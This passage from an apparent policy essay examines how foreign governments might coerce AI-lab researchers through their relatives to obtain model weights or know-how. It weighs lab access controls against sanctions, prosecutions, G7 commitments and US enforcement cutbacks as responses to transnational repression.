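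Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to model weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Weights are very large files, so this limit on speed means a thief would need a long time to get them out. But the security standard Anthropic was then meeting did not aim to stop a state that specifically targeted the company by compromising an insider, as a state does when it coerces an employee through relatives. The company has since released much stronger models, and its defences may also have changed.

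Limits on access protect files better than they protect ideas, or what a researcher knows about the lab's plans and her colleagues. She can explain some training methods in a conversation, without moving a large file or getting a second signature. A lab can tell fewer people about its best results, but researchers need to know what their colleagues have tried, and too much secrecy would slow the work that the lab wants to protect.

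Limits on access can also protect the employee, if the officer pressuring her knows about them. Telling him "I can't copy it, and nobody can alone" is safer than refusing, because he then has no reason to punish her father for defiance. A lab could publish the general rule without revealing how its systems enforce it. The officer might then ask for something smaller, but she would have a better chance of persuading him that she was not worth the effort.

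### Making governments pay

Host states can prosecute an officer's local helpers and sometimes the officer himself, as the New Jersey Fox Hunt convictions and Xu's trial showed. Australia's 2018 foreign interference law had produced only three cases by October 2025, according to Vaughan and Gorokhovskaia, and just one of them concerned transnational repression. In August 2025, prosecutors in that case charged a Chinese Australian with gathering information on a Buddhist association for Chinese police. The law protects an "Australian democratic political right or duty", so it may not cover non-citizens. A demand for a chip design also seems unlikely to interfere with a right to vote or protest, though Australia's espionage laws might cover it.

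Governments can sanction people their courts can't reach. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has sanctioned 18 Saudis over the 2018 murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and by December 2024 had restricted visas for more than 100 officials and family members from eight places. The visa policy named after Khashoggi covers "serious, extraterritorial counter-dissident activities", including those against dissidents' families. It does not clearly cover an officer who visits a chemist's brother in China to find out about her laboratory, because she is not a dissident and the officer never leaves China.

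On 17 June 2025, the leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, issued a statement calling transnational repression a threat to national security and human rights. They promised to improve detection and build a joint "resilience and response framework". The statement is not binding. Canada, which held the G7 presidency that year, had made the subject a priority. In the US Congress, the Transnational Repression Policy Act was still pending in July 2026. It would require a government-wide strategy led by the State Department, authorise training for federal, state and local officials, and oblige the Justice Department to do more outreach. As the Congressional Research Service summarises it, the bill would help a local police officer recognise transnational repression when an engineer reported it, but the summary does not suggest that it would become a US crime for officials to visit her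 parents in China.

Meanwhile the United States has cut back some of its work against transnational repression. *Trump Is Undermining Policies Against Transnational Repression* (Schenkkan, 2025) contrasts the G7 promise with the administration's record. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and NBC Connecticut reported that three squads of around 50 agents and support staff were looking for other assignments. Bondi's memo, quoted in The Bulwark's *Pam Bondi's Gift to Foreign Influence Peddlers*, limited criminal charges under two foreign-agent laws to conduct resembling traditional espionage. Prosecutors have used such charges against people who intimidated dissidents.

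The memo should make little difference when an officer recruits someone at an AI lab, because that is very like traditional espionage. The loss of staff could matter more. *Failure to Protect* (2026), a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee report that is sharply critical of the administration, found that the administration had moved agents, analysts and lawyers from national security to immigration enforcement, and had paused, cancelled or politicised almost $1 billion in security grants. This shift in staff makes the government less able to help foreign-national researchers and more frightening for them to approach. Some work continues. Prosecutors won the New York police station case in May 2026, and in July the State Department began seeking proposals for new research on transnational repression.

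Nobody has measured whether any of this deters the governments concerned. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan argue that expelling diplomats damages a government's reputation, and they praise Canada for expelling seven Indian diplomats over the murder of the Sikh activist Hardeep Singh Nijjar. Mark Kersten, a criminologist who gave evidence alongside Juneau, objects that a government has little to fear if its agents are only sent home, and he wants Canada to try them. But agents who are tried can also be sent home, as Xu was in a prisoner exchange about six years after his arrest.

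The number of governments that Freedom House has recorded using transnational repression rose from 38 at the end of 2022 to 54 at the end of 2025, while democracies were paying more attention to the problem. Better reporting may explain some of the rise, and the number might have risen further without sanctions and trials. The Hong Kong case is more direct evidence of whether sanctions deter governments. In March 2025 the United States sanctioned six people over the city's use of its security laws against 19 activists abroad. In July the Hong Kong authorities issued another round of bounties, and in February 2026 a Hong Kong court convicted Anna Kwok's father.
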